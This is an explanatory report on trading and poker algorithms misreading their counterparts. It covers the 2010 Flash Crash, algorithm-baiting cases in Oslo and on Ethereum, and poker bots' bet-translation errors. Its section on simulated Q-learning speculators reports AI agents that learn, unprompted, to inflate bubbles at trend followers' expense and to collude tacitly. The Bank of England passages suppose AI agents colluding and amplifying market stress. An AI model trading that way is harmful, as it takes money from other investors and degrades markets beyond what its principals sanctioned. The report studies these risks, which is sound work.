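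Holding a small inventory works well for an intermediary when sellers respond to price. The intermediary buys a few contracts, the price falls, some sellers decide to wait, buyers come in at the lower price, and the intermediary can sell again within a minute or two. The fund's program kept selling as the price fell. Intermediaries also couldn't see that so much of the selling came from one seller, or how much it had left to sell, because the order book shows no names.

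The evidence that the intermediaries had the wrong model is weaker than the evidence that the seller did. The seller's 9% rule is on record, but the intermediaries' programs are secret, so nobody outside the firms knows what they assumed about sellers. A firm that understood the situation perfectly might still have refused to hold more than a few hundred contracts.

### Penny trades

The E-mini was already recovering when the worst disorder reached individual shares and exchange-traded funds. Many firms' systems paused automatically once prices moved beyond a preset limit, so that people could decide what to do. Some firms kept trading but widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, while others left altogether. Firms later told regulators that they stayed out because the prices might have been data errors, because exchanges might cancel trades and leave them with one half of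 a hedge, or because they were close to their limits on losses or positions.

The fear of bad data was reasonable. According to ForexLive's (2010) summary of the official findings, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more for over five minutes, starting at 2:44 p.m.

Sell orders kept arriving, including many from small investors who had told their brokers to sell if a share fell below a certain price. With the real buyers gone, some of these orders were filled at placeholder quotes, which market makers posted at prices such as one cent only because the rules required them to quote something. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40.

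### Why doubt about the model empties a market

Economists have explained why traders withdraw by changing how a Bayesian trader uses its hypotheses. In *Model Uncertainty and Liquidity* (2009), Bryan Routledge and Stanley Zin study a dealer who doesn't know which of several probability models is right and judges each decision by the model that gives it the worst expected result.

In an invented example, a dealer has two models of the E-mini. In one, the selling is almost over and the expected price in ten minutes is 1,120. In the other, a large seller is still active and the expected price is 1,080. A dealer who gives these models probabilities of 80% and 20% values a contract at 0.8 × 1,120 + 0.2 × 1,080 = 1,112, and will buy slightly below that and sell slightly above. A cautious dealer instead assumes the worst case for each side, bidding no more than 1,080 to buy and asking at least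 1,120 to sell. Anyone who values the contract within that 40-point gap has no reason to trade with this dealer.

Ordinary dislike of risk has a milder effect. A dealer with no inventory and a single model, in which the price has mean m and variance s², would pay up to about

m − (a/2)qs²

per contract for q contracts, where a measures the dislike of risk. The discount shrinks towards zero as q gets smaller, so there is always some small trade worth making. The cautious dealer's 40-point gap is still there for a single contract.

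David Easley and Maureen O'Hara reach a similar result in *Liquidity and Valuation in an Uncertain World* (2010). Their traders change their position only if the new one looks better under every model they consider. At a price of 1,100, buying looks bad under one of the two models in the example and selling looks bad under the other, so these traders do nothing, and dealers can post prices that nobody accepts.

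Adding an unlikely hypothesis does a Bayesian learner little harm, but each model these traders add can only widen the range of prices at which they refuse to trade, even if the model is very improbable.

Dealers can also withdraw without doubting their models. Kirilenko and colleagues describe a theory by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang (2008) in which constant presence in a market is costly, so market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a rare, very large sale. When one comes, the price must fall far enough to compensate them for taking on more risk. A simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) also produces a crash from very few conditions. A program sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, each sale moves the price more when recent prices have been volatile, and the price falls 9.2% and recovers within minutes. The simulated market is thin, and its designers modelled it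 partly on 2010, so the result shows only that such a sale can be enough to cause a crash.

The firms' explanations fit the doubt-based theories fairly well, since a trader who can't tell a crash from a data error is unsure which model applies. Loss limits and the fear of cancelled trades fit Huang and Wang's account better. Both mechanisms probably contributed, but the public record doesn't show how much each did.

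### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, with codes for the accounts on both sides. More than 15,000 accounts traded. They classified an account as an intermediary if, over the first three days, it traded at least a modest amount, ended each day with a net position that was small relative to its volume, and stayed close to that position during the day. They labelled the 16 most active of these accounts high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. Because they based the labels on trading before 6 May, an account that behaved strangely during the crash stayed in its group.

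For each second, they then compared the change in each group's holdings with the price changes in that second and the previous 20 seconds, and tested whether the relationship was different during the crash. For high-frequency traders, the relationship barely changed while prices fell, but several parts of it changed during the recovery. For market makers, it changed in both phases.

Kirilenko and colleagues drew more cautious conclusions over time. In a 2011 draft, they wrote that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In a 2014 draft, they wrote that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. In the published article, they make the narrower claim that those traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell, and they say that their regressions don't establish cause.

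High-frequency traders can worsen a crash without changing how they trade. On the three ordinary days, they did about 34% of all aggressive selling (selling to buy orders already in the book), but 55% of the aggressive selling in the last 100 contracts before the best buying price dropped. They were good at selling to the last buyers at a price just before it fell. This costs slower traders a little money in a normal market, but it can speed up the fall when a market is running out of buyers.

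The result weakens the claim that the fastest traders froze or overreacted on the way down, but it doesn't show that they had a good model of the seller, because a program that fails to recognise an unusual counterpart will also carry on as before. The data also leave out the orders that traders placed and cancelled, where freezing would appear. They cover only completed trades, so they can't show who removed the offers that vanished from the book before 2:45:28.

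### Objections to the official account, and Sarao

Critics questioned whether the fund's program deserved so much of the blame. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers for others to accept. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that only half of its orders were of this passive kind, as Kirilenko and colleagues report. Menkveld and Yueshen think the link between E-minis and the matching exchange-traded fund broke down, so that buyers in one market no longer helped the other. Easley, O'Hara and a co-author found signs of abnormal order flow hours before the crash. The 9% rule is still open to criticism because it set the program's pace by volume whichever kind of order it used, but these accounts make the program look more like one cause among several.

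In April 2015, US authorities charged another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. According to the CFTC, his program kept $170 million to $200 million of sell orders slightly above the market price for over two hours on 6 May, moving them whenever the price moved so that hardly anyone could fill them. These orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

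If intermediaries' programs judged selling pressure from the order book, Sarao was a second counterpart that they misread, this time because he deliberately deceived them. But he turned his program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), conclude that the spoofing is highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the regulators' original explanation fits the data. Sarao used similar methods on many other days, and the market didn't crash.

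### Trading halts

The five-second pause is the most encouraging part of the episode because it worked without anyone having to identify the seller. It gave buyers time to notice that E-minis were cheap, and it interrupted the loop in which trading volume led to more selling. But one recovery is weak evidence, and the price might have risen anyway. The pause also covered only the E-mini, and many of the share trades at absurd prices took place after it.

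Regulators have since extended halts to individual shares. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a share's price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole stock market when the index falls 7%. But Avanidhar Subrahmanyam pointed out in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) that traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which brings the halt closer.

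### The Bank of England's warnings about AI agents

In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that a similar crash could happen among AI traders. He warned of trading agents that their own firms don't fully understand and that might collude or amplify shocks, according to Global Trading's article of the same name. However, Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets.

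The warnings became more specific in 2026. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden warned that agents could "amplify volatility in stress" if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers, and asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models. Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech the Bank lists as *Principals and Agents*. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), Hall said that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision.

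According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee's November assessment adds that agents could put pressure on liquidity even when each one pursues its intended objective. This happened in 2010, when the fund's program did exactly what its rule required. The committee judges that the use of agents in the most important financial functions is limited so far. In a survey that the Bank and another UK regulator published in October, 46% of the firms that completed it in full had agents that can act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

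In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, but people may lack the concepts to express an agent's decision rule. Human traders would then face counterparts outside their model class, and more data might not help. This problem is closer to the one the intermediaries faced in 2010.

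### A simulation of synchronised selling

The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents lead to herding. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), already published by an independent researcher, simulates AI advisers that manage savings for many clients. Each adviser forms a view of 20 shares, and many also have automatic safety rules. Half reduce their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve them after a loss of 15%. Sales push prices down, which raises measured volatility and sets off more sales.

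In the simplest version of the model, an initial fall grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − κ), where κ is the further fall that the rules' selling causes for each point of decline. At κ = 0.5, the fall doubles. This factor has the same form as the one for the 9% rule. Kohli's full model is less prone to runaway falls because each extra sale moves the price by less than the one before, so the chain of sales dies out.

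Kohli measures the damage by the five-day fall that the agents' trading causes in the worst 1% of cases. This fall is 0.6% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.4% when they manage 5%, and 2.2% when they manage 15%. That is roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the fall with traditional automated advisers that hold the same views but review each client only once a month. These estimates are noisy, with a ratio of 1.82 plus or minus 0.79 at a 5% share.

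Market-wide selling differs little whether the advisers run on one AI model or many, which is the result most relevant to the Bank's worry. Views about shares mostly move money from one share to another, so the purchases and sales largely cancel out in the index. But the safety rules make everyone sell everything at once. Sharing a model matters more when the model goes wrong. A burst of false bad news that reaches only one provider's agents lowers the index by about 1.05% if that provider serves 80% of clients, but by 0.19% if it is one of ten equal providers.

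Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents added. At a 10% share, they would have deepened the 2020 crash, in which the simulated index fell 40%, by another 8.6 percentage points. They would not have deepened the slower decline of 2008, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. Giving agents different thresholds, spreading their sales over several days, and limiting their share of trading together reduce the worst-case falls by 63%. Much of the difference between the fund's sale on 6 May and its earlier one was that the earlier sale was spread over five hours.

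Kohli's agents follow formulas and have no beliefs about who is on the other side, so the study can't show what a wrong model of a counterpart would add. The buyers are also represented by a formula. Prices move further when volatility is high, but no dealer can decide to stop trading, and trades like those in Accenture at a penny a share cannot occur in the simulation.

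## Trading algorithms that others learned to predict and bait

Most of the damage on 6 May 2010 was accidental, but Sarao deliberately placed fake orders to mislead other people's programs. A trader who knows how an algorithm will respond can also bait it with real trades.

### Two day traders in Oslo

Timber Hill, a subsidiary of the US broker Interactive Brokers, was a market maker that used an algorithm to set its prices. According to Information Age, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, independently worked out how the algorithm reacted to trades. Larsen told a newspaper that its behaviour was fairly obvious after a few trades against it. According to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*, police accused the men of inflating the share prices of three companies on the Oslo Stock Exchange between November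 2007 and March 2008. Few people traded these shares, so other orders were unlikely to interfere with theirs.

A market maker normally raises its quotes after someone buys, because the buyer may know good news about the company. It should usually raise them more after a large purchase than after a small one. The forum post *Two Norwegian stock traders convicted for outsmarting an automated electronic broker* describes an algorithm that would buy shares for more than it had sold them for. An algorithm would have this weakness if it moved its quotes by the same amount after every trade, however small.

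In an invented example, the algorithm offers to buy a share at 9.95 kroner and sell at 10.05. It raises both quotes by 0.05 after each purchase and lowers them by 0.05 after each sale.

| Trader's action | Price per share | Algorithm's quotes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 2,000 shares | 10.05 | 10.00 / 10.10 |
| Buys 10 shares, nine times | 10.10, rising to 10.50 | 10.45 / 10.55 |
| Sells all 2,090 shares | 10.45 | 10.40 / 10.50 |

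The trader pays 21,027 kroner, receives 21,840.50, and makes 813.50. Nearly all the profit comes from the first 2,000 shares. If s is the gap between the two quotes and d is the step, the gain on each of those shares after k purchases is

kd − s.

The profit here is 10 × 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.40 kroner, and the trader makes a profit with any number of purchases above two. The trick fails if the quotes move in proportion to the number of shares traded. The nine small purchases then barely change the price, and selling the shares pushes it back down through the levels it rose through, so the trader loses the gap between the quotes.

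The fixed step implies a model of the buyer in which every purchase is equally good evidence about the company. A trader who buys ten shares just to move the quotes is outside that model class. The algorithm overreacts to these small purchases in the same way each time, so the trader can exploit it. Timber Hill's actual rule may have been more complicated, but two people working separately found it predictable.

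An Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010. *Norwegian traders convicted for outsmarting US stock broker algorithm* reports that Veiby, who had made the most trades, got a suspended sentence of 120 days and a fine of about £18,000, while Larsen got a suspended sentence of 90 days and a fine of about £11,500. The men won on appeal, and prosecutors then took the case to Norway's Supreme Court. In 2012 the court ruled for the traders, three votes to two, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*.

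### Bots that trade around other people's orders

Ethereum is a cryptocurrency network that records transactions on a public ledger in batches called blocks. Traders can often see an order before it becomes final, and some run bots that profit by trading just before and just after it, which is called a sandwich trade.

A common kind of exchange on Ethereum is a program that holds a pool of two currencies and sets prices so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. In an invented example without fees, the pool holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, and a customer submits an order to buy tokens with $10,000. A bot detects the order and first buys 9,091 tokens for $10,000, which pushes up the price. The customer's $10,000 then buys only 7,576 tokens. The bot sells its tokens for $11,803, a profit of $1,803.

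The profit depends on the order of the three trades, which the bot doesn't control. Steptoe's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024) sets out the indictment's account of the process. A bot sends its planned trades as a bundle to a builder, who combines bundles from many bots into a block. The builder passes the block to a relay, which submits it to a validator. The network picks validators at random to propose blocks. Each validator must deposit 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and can lose it for breaking the protocol. About 90% of validators used MEV-Boost, the software that connects them to the relays.

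A validator who saw a bundle in time could rearrange it at the bot's expense. The relay was therefore supposed to hide a block's contents until the validator had signed a commitment to publish it. At a hearing covered in DL News' *Court dispatch*, prosecutors pointed out that the software's specifications described it as designed to prevent validators from modifying blocks. The bots relied on this protection, and their trading rules included no response to a validator who could read and change a block.

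In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno were running more than a dozen validators. They had spent months planning and studying how particular bots traded, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*. When the network chose one of their validators, they submitted eight orders to buy rarely traded coins. Three traders' bots spent about $25 million on the same coins, expecting to sell them moments later at a higher price. The validator then sent the relay a defective commitment. The relay didn't check it properly and released the contents of the block, and the brothers replaced their purchases with sales.

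Suppose that in the invented pool, the counterpart already owns 100,000 tokens and, once the bot has bought, sells them all instead of buying. The sale brings in $57,619, compared with $50,000 if the bot had stayed out. The bot's tokens would now fetch only $2,381, so it has lost $7,619, the same amount the counterpart gained from the bot's purchase. The real bots did worse because their final sales never went through. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports an example from the trial in which a bot paid $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of tokens.

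The bots' owners testified that they wouldn't have allowed the trades had they known what would follow. They had an interest in saying so, but it's hard to see why anyone would have made these trades knowingly. A better opponent model may not have prevented their losses. The bots' assumption was true of any validator who couldn't get past the relay, so it would have looked safe based on past blocks. The flaw was in someone else's software, and Flashbots, the organisation behind MEV-Boost, issued a fix within 24 hours.

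The bait itself shouldn't have been a complete surprise. The defence filing cites a 2021 news report about a trader who made $250,000 by setting a trap for similar bots. A limit on how much a bot could spend on a coin with few other buyers would have reduced the losses, without anyone having to predict how validators would behave.

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and related conspiracies. The trial began in October 2025 and ended in a mistrial on 7 November because the jury couldn't agree. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men of all charges, so there will be no retrial.

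### Algorithms that learn to create a bubble

Larsen, Veiby and the Peraire-Buenos each worked out a program's rule themselves. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found in simulations of a financial market that software can also learn such a rule by trial and error. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* summarises two of their 2025 working papers, one on manipulation and one on collusion.

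The simulation of manipulation includes speculators, who learn about changes in an asset's underlying value, and trend followers, who buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. The speculators are programs that use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total profit it can expect from taking action a in market state s. In the standard version, it updates the estimate after each trade:

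new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the profit the program has just made, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number α sets how much weight a new experience gets, and γ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, less often over time.

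Goldstein calls this basic version reactive because the program only responds to past outcomes. The manipulation study uses coupled Q-learning, which has extra structure that lets the program anticipate and plan for future events. When the underlying value rises, speculators with this ability buy until the price is well above it, then sell until price and value meet again. They make money from the trend followers both as the price rises and as it falls. They never communicate, and nobody programs them to manipulate the price.

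A simple hypothetical market shows why this can be profitable. The asset is always worth $100, and its price is $100 plus $1 for each contract that the speculators and trend followers together hold. The trend followers hold half a contract for each dollar the price rose in the previous round, or short half a contract for each dollar it fell. Everyone who trades in a round does so at the average of that round's opening and closing prices.

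| Round | Speculators hold | Trend followers hold | Closing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $100.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | $110.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | $115.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | $102.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −6.25 | $93.75 |

The speculators buy at an average of $105 and sell at an average of $108.75, so they make $3.75 on each contract and $37.50 in all. The price then swings around $100 and gradually settles there. The market maker on the other side of these trades breaks even, so the trend followers lose the same $37.50.

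More generally, if the speculators buy n contracts and the trend followers hold b contracts for each dollar of price rise, the profit per contract is

(n/2)(b + b²).

The profit is zero if there are no trend followers. It also disappears if trading costs are high enough, which is why the speculators need to trade together. Suppose buying and selling a contract costs $1 in total. One speculator trading one contract alone would gain 37.5 cents before costs and lose money overall. Ten speculators trading one contract each at the same time would make $2.75 apiece after costs.

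But each of the ten would do better by selling a round before the others. A lone early seller makes $7 before costs, and the other nine get $3 each. Speculators therefore cannot sustain a joint bubble unless something deters early selling. Goldstein says the mechanism in the simulations is more complex than the one behind the group's collusion result but somewhat similar to it. Planning ability also matters, since reactive Q-learners do not produce the same pattern. Neither do speculators who act independently.

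Goldstein describes the shape of these bubbles but not the size of the profits, so it's hard to judge how much real trend followers would lose. He also argues that such experiments should carry over well to real markets, because the algorithms cannot tell a simulation from a real market. That is reasonable for the algorithms but not for the trend followers they target, who can change their rule or run out of capital if they keep losing money. A strategy that took many rounds to learn may then stop working before it has earned much.

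### The separate result on collusion

In the collusion study, the speculators trade with a market maker, long-term investors who ignore news, and others who trade at random. Speculators who trade heavily on good information move the price against each other. A cartel would trade less heavily and earn more over time. Goldstein reports that reactive Q-learners reach profits above the competitive level when there is little or a lot of random trading, but not in between.

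When there is little random trading, the programs hold back because they have learned that a price beyond a certain threshold sets off aggressive trading by the others. Goldstein calls this mechanism artificial intelligence. When there is a lot of random trading, they hold back by mistake, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Aggressive trading sometimes loses money through bad luck, and a program that has had a few such losses may stop trying it and never learn that it is profitable overall.

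Both mechanisms hurt other traders by leaving the market with less liquidity and less informative prices, without baiting anyone. The bubbles, however, work only because trend followers respond predictably to rising prices.

### What the targets had in common

| Target | Its response | The bait | What the bait risked | The counterpart it was built for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber Hill's algorithm | Raises quotes after a purchase | Small purchases | The gap between quotes | A buyer who wants the shares |
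| Sandwich bots | Trade around a pending order | Orders for rarely traded coins | A validator's deposit | A customer whose order will go through |
| Trend followers | Buy after a rise | Joint buying by speculators | Selling too late | Buyers reacting to news |

The bait was cheap in each case. For example, a validator's deposit of 32 ether is worth about $57,000 at the November 2026 price, and the brothers' trades brought in about $25 million. None of the targets checked whether the counterpart was the kind it was built for. Timber Hill's algorithm had little chance to, since small purchases look much alike, but its trading record could have shown that it kept losing money after runs of tiny purchases.

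A fixed response becomes a weakness when a counterpart can trigger it and gain more than the trigger costs. The random guesser in the coin game always follows the same rule, but nobody can profit from knowing it. Designers can therefore reduce the danger without identifying the counterpart, for example by moving quotes in proportion to the size of a trade.

The sandwich bots also exploited others, making money from customers whose orders they could predict. They were easy to bait because they reliably went after such orders. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) links to a report that another bot of this kind lost $7.5 million to a different trap.

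### Whether outguessing a machine is manipulation

Defence lawyers in both countries argued that a program's owner is responsible for what the program does. Veiby's lawyer said his client had some idea how the computer would change its prices, but that this didn't make him responsible for the changes. The Peraire-Buenos' lawyers wrote that the bots' own pre-programmed trades had caused the losses. This argument can't settle the question alone, because the victim of an ordinary swindle also hands over the money voluntarily.

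The courts put more weight on whether anyone had been dishonest. Norway's Supreme Court found that Larsen and Veiby had acted with full transparency. Two expert witnesses had told the court that such trades were common practice, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*. Spoofing, the offence to which Sarao pleaded guilty, is different because the orders are deceptive. One US appeals court held that they can be fraudulent because they give false information about supply and demand.

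Prosecutors argued that the Peraire-Buenos had also deceived the market, because nearly every step was meant to trick the bots and swapping a purchase for a sale was itself a deception. The defence replied that placing the bait orders involved no promise about the sequence of trades in the block. Clarke ruled that the government had not proved any material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. The validator's commitment did contain false data, but the relay never examined it, so the data "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient".

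By this reasoning, the prosecution would have had a stronger case if the relay had checked the data and been fooled. Oddly, software that checks less may therefore give its users less protection under fraud law.

Another disagreement is whether there were any rules to break. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralised finance, argued in a brief that traders on regulated exchanges agree to rules against spoofing, but that Ethereum's validators agree to no terms. Prosecutors considered this irrelevant. Clarke sided with the defence and described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". But Larsen and Veiby won their case even though they had traded on a regulated exchange.

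Clarke compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, who in 2022 used inflated collateral to borrow over $100 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform. A jury convicted Eisenberg, but a judge overturned the verdict in May 2025 (WilmerHale, *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*, 2025). Prosecutors appealed, so the law may still change. Clarke ruled only that the evidence could not support these charges. She did not decide whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke some other law.

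Some critics see no reason to protect trading programs from people who use the same tactics. Techdirt's *Traders Convicted For Figuring Out Auto Trading Algorithm; How Is That Illegal?* points out that these programs exist to find and exploit patterns in other people's trades. The best reply is that the program's owner may not be the only one who loses money. A market maker that keeps losing to bait will probably widen the gap between its buying and selling prices, so its other customers will get worse prices.

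Courts will find learning algorithms harder to judge. Goldstein notes that regulators look for communication or intent when they suspect people of collusion, and the simulated speculators have neither. Their bubbles involve real trades and no false statements, so a court that followed the Norwegian reasoning might find nothing to punish. Goldstein thinks regulators may need a different approach for markets where algorithms do much of the trading.

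## Poker programs and bets they had no entry for

Timber Hill kept its pricing rule secret, so outsiders could only guess what it assumed about buyers. Poker researchers publish how their programs work and sometimes let others test them, which makes it possible to measure how much a program loses when an opponent does something its model leaves out.

### A game with too many bets

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. Five public cards then appear in three stages, with three cards on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. The players bet before the flop and after each stage. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. Before each deal, one player must put in a small bet called the small blind, and the other a larger one called the big blind. Results are usually measured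 in big blinds.

In no-limit poker, players can bet any whole number of chips, up to all they have left. With blinds of 50 and 100 and stacks of 20,000, the first player can raise to any of 19,801 amounts.

The best programs of the time used game abstraction, the method of solving a simplified version of this game. Designers grouped similar hands and kept only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. The program computed an approximate Nash equilibrium of the small game before play began, then looked up its moves during the match. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes one such program, Claudico, which Ganzfried created with Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. They chose its bet sizes by hand, from a tenth of the pot up to all-in (a bet of every remaining chip). The computation ran for several months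 on 961 processor cores.

### Reading an unlisted bet as a listed one

Opponents are free to bet amounts that the small game leaves out. The usual remedy was action translation, in which the program treats an unlisted bet as one of the nearest listed sizes and looks up the reply to that. Claudico used a formula called the pseudo-harmonic mapping. If the opponent bets x, and the nearest listed sizes are A below and B above, all as fractions of the pot, the program reads the bet as A with probability

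f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)),

and otherwise as B.

In Ganzfried's example, the opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, so x = 0.2. The nearest listed options are a check, which counts as a bet of zero, and a quarter-pot bet. The formula gives (0.05 × 1) / (0.25 × 1.2) = 1/6, so the program treats the bet as a check one time in six and as a quarter-pot bet the rest of the time.

The formula comes from exact solutions of simplified poker games. In one such game, the bettor knows whether their hand will win, and the other player can only call or fold. A bluff of x pots wins one pot if the other player folds and loses x pots if they call, so calling with probability 1/(1 + x) makes bluffing break even. For a bet of a fifth of the pot, that is 5/6. Translation produces the same figure. One time in six the program reads a check and always stays in, and otherwise it calls as often as it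 should against a quarter-pot bet, which is 4/5 of the time. The total is 1/6 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 5/6. This works for any bet between two listed sizes, because

f(x) / (1 + A) + (1 − f(x)) / (1 + B) = 1 / (1 + x).

In a game that ends after one bet, a program that translates an unlisted bet into one it has an entry for calls exactly as often as it should. Real hands usually go on after the bet, and the program then continues from a position in its smaller game where the pot differs in size from the real one.

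### Claudico against four professionals

Claudico played four of the best human specialists, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, at a Pittsburgh casino from 24 April to 8 May 2015. Each played 20,000 hands, for a total of 80,000. To reduce the role of luck, the organisers paired the humans and dealt each pair the same hands in separate rooms, giving Claudico in one room the cards that its human opponent held in the other.

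The humans won by 732,713 chips, or about 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level, so if the sides were equally good, luck alone would produce a margin this large between 5% and 10% of the time. Professionals have sometimes beaten each other by more, as when Polk beat another specialist, Ben Sulsky, by about 247 thousandths of a big blind per hand in 2013.

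An earlier version of Claudico had won the 2014 computer poker competition, beating every other program by a statistically significant margin. Most of those programs also played fixed approximations of an equilibrium, whereas the professionals looked for weaknesses and adapted.

Ganzfried describes two hands in which Claudico folded after committing a large part of its stack. In one, it held an ace and a four of the same suit against a pair of nines. Claudico translated its opponent's raise before the flop into a smaller one. It had put in close to 10,000 chips but was using a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000.

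The mistake matters because a player who already has more chips in the pot needs to add fewer to stay in. If the decision was whether to put in the rest of its stack, Claudico had to add 10,000 chips to compete for a final pot of 40,000, so it needed to win at least 25% of the time. Its hand would beat a pair of nines about 33% of the time. If it had put in only 7,000 chips so far, it would have had to add 13,000 and win at least 32.5% of the time. Folding would be reasonable in that case, since the opponent might have held a stronger hand than nines.

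In the other hand, Claudico held a king and a ten. It had the highest pair available and was one diamond short of a flush. On the flop, the opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest raise on Claudico's list. Claudico read this as a call, which the formula made only about 3% likely. When the opponent went all-in on the turn, Claudico folded, although it had put in about three-quarters of its stack. It needed roughly a 12.5% chance of winning to justify adding the last 5,000 chips.

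Ganzfried and Polk reviewed the logs of both hands after the match and agreed that the folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico's strategy assumed. This is good evidence that the wrong pot size caused the folds, but it doesn't show how much of the professionals' 732,713-chip win came from such errors. Polk considered them Claudico's biggest weakness, but Ganzfried also describes a separate flaw in how it chose hands for very large bluffs.

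### Why better translation was not enough

A small misreading early in a hand can become a large one later. In an invented example, the pot is 1,000 chips and each player has 19,500 left. The program's list of bet sizes includes half-pot and full-pot bets, and the opponent bets 750. The formula maps this to a half-pot bet with probability 3/7, or about 43%. Suppose that happens and the program calls. On each of the next two rounds, one player bets the size of the pot and the other calls.

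| Stage | Real pot | Real stack left | Pot in the program's model | Stack left in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the 750 bet | 2,500 | 18,750 | 2,000 | 19,000 |
| One round later | 7,500 | 16,250 | 6,000 | 17,000 |
| Two rounds later | 22,500 | 8,750 | 18,000 | 11,000 |

The error in the program's own stake has grown from 250 chips to 2,250. If the opponent now goes all-in, the program needs a 22% chance of winning to call but will use a strategy that requires 27.5%.

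A different formula would change how often the program rounds up or down, but it would have the wrong pot size either way. Ganzfried calls this mismatch the off-tree problem, because the real hand has left the tree of positions the program solved. Adding more bet sizes narrows the gaps between them, but it also makes the game larger, and computing time and memory limit how many sizes a designer can include. Some programs from the University of Alberta dealt with the problem by choosing their next bet to bring the pot back to a listed size, but this means making a bet they wouldn't otherwise make.

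Choosing randomly between the two readings gives only limited protection. An opponent can't predict which bets will produce a bad fold, but can profit on average by repeating such bets. Opponents could therefore exploit Claudico's errors even though each one was unlikely.

Claudico already had a partial fix. On the river, it solved the rest of the hand again with the actual pot size. Polk thought this was the strongest part of its play, but both bad folds came before the river.

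### How much unlisted bets can cost

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured the weakness with a method called local best response. It plays against a program whose strategy it can query, and it works as follows:

1. It starts by treating every pair of private cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities, based on how often the program would take that action with each pair.
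3. It calculates the expected profit from folding, calling and each bet it is considering, on the assumption that nobody bets again.
4. It takes the most profitable action.

If there is no bet to call, a bet of b into a pot of P has an expected profit of

F × P + (1 − F) × [w(P + b) − (1 − w)b],

where F is the probability that the program folds and w is the probability of beating the hands it would continue with. For example, if the program folds 40% of the time to a bet of 500 into a pot of 1,000, and the bettor beats the remaining hands 30% of the time, the bet is worth 400 + 0.6 × (450 − 350) = 460 chips.

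The method looks only one action ahead, so a perfect opponent would win at least as much. The method's winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

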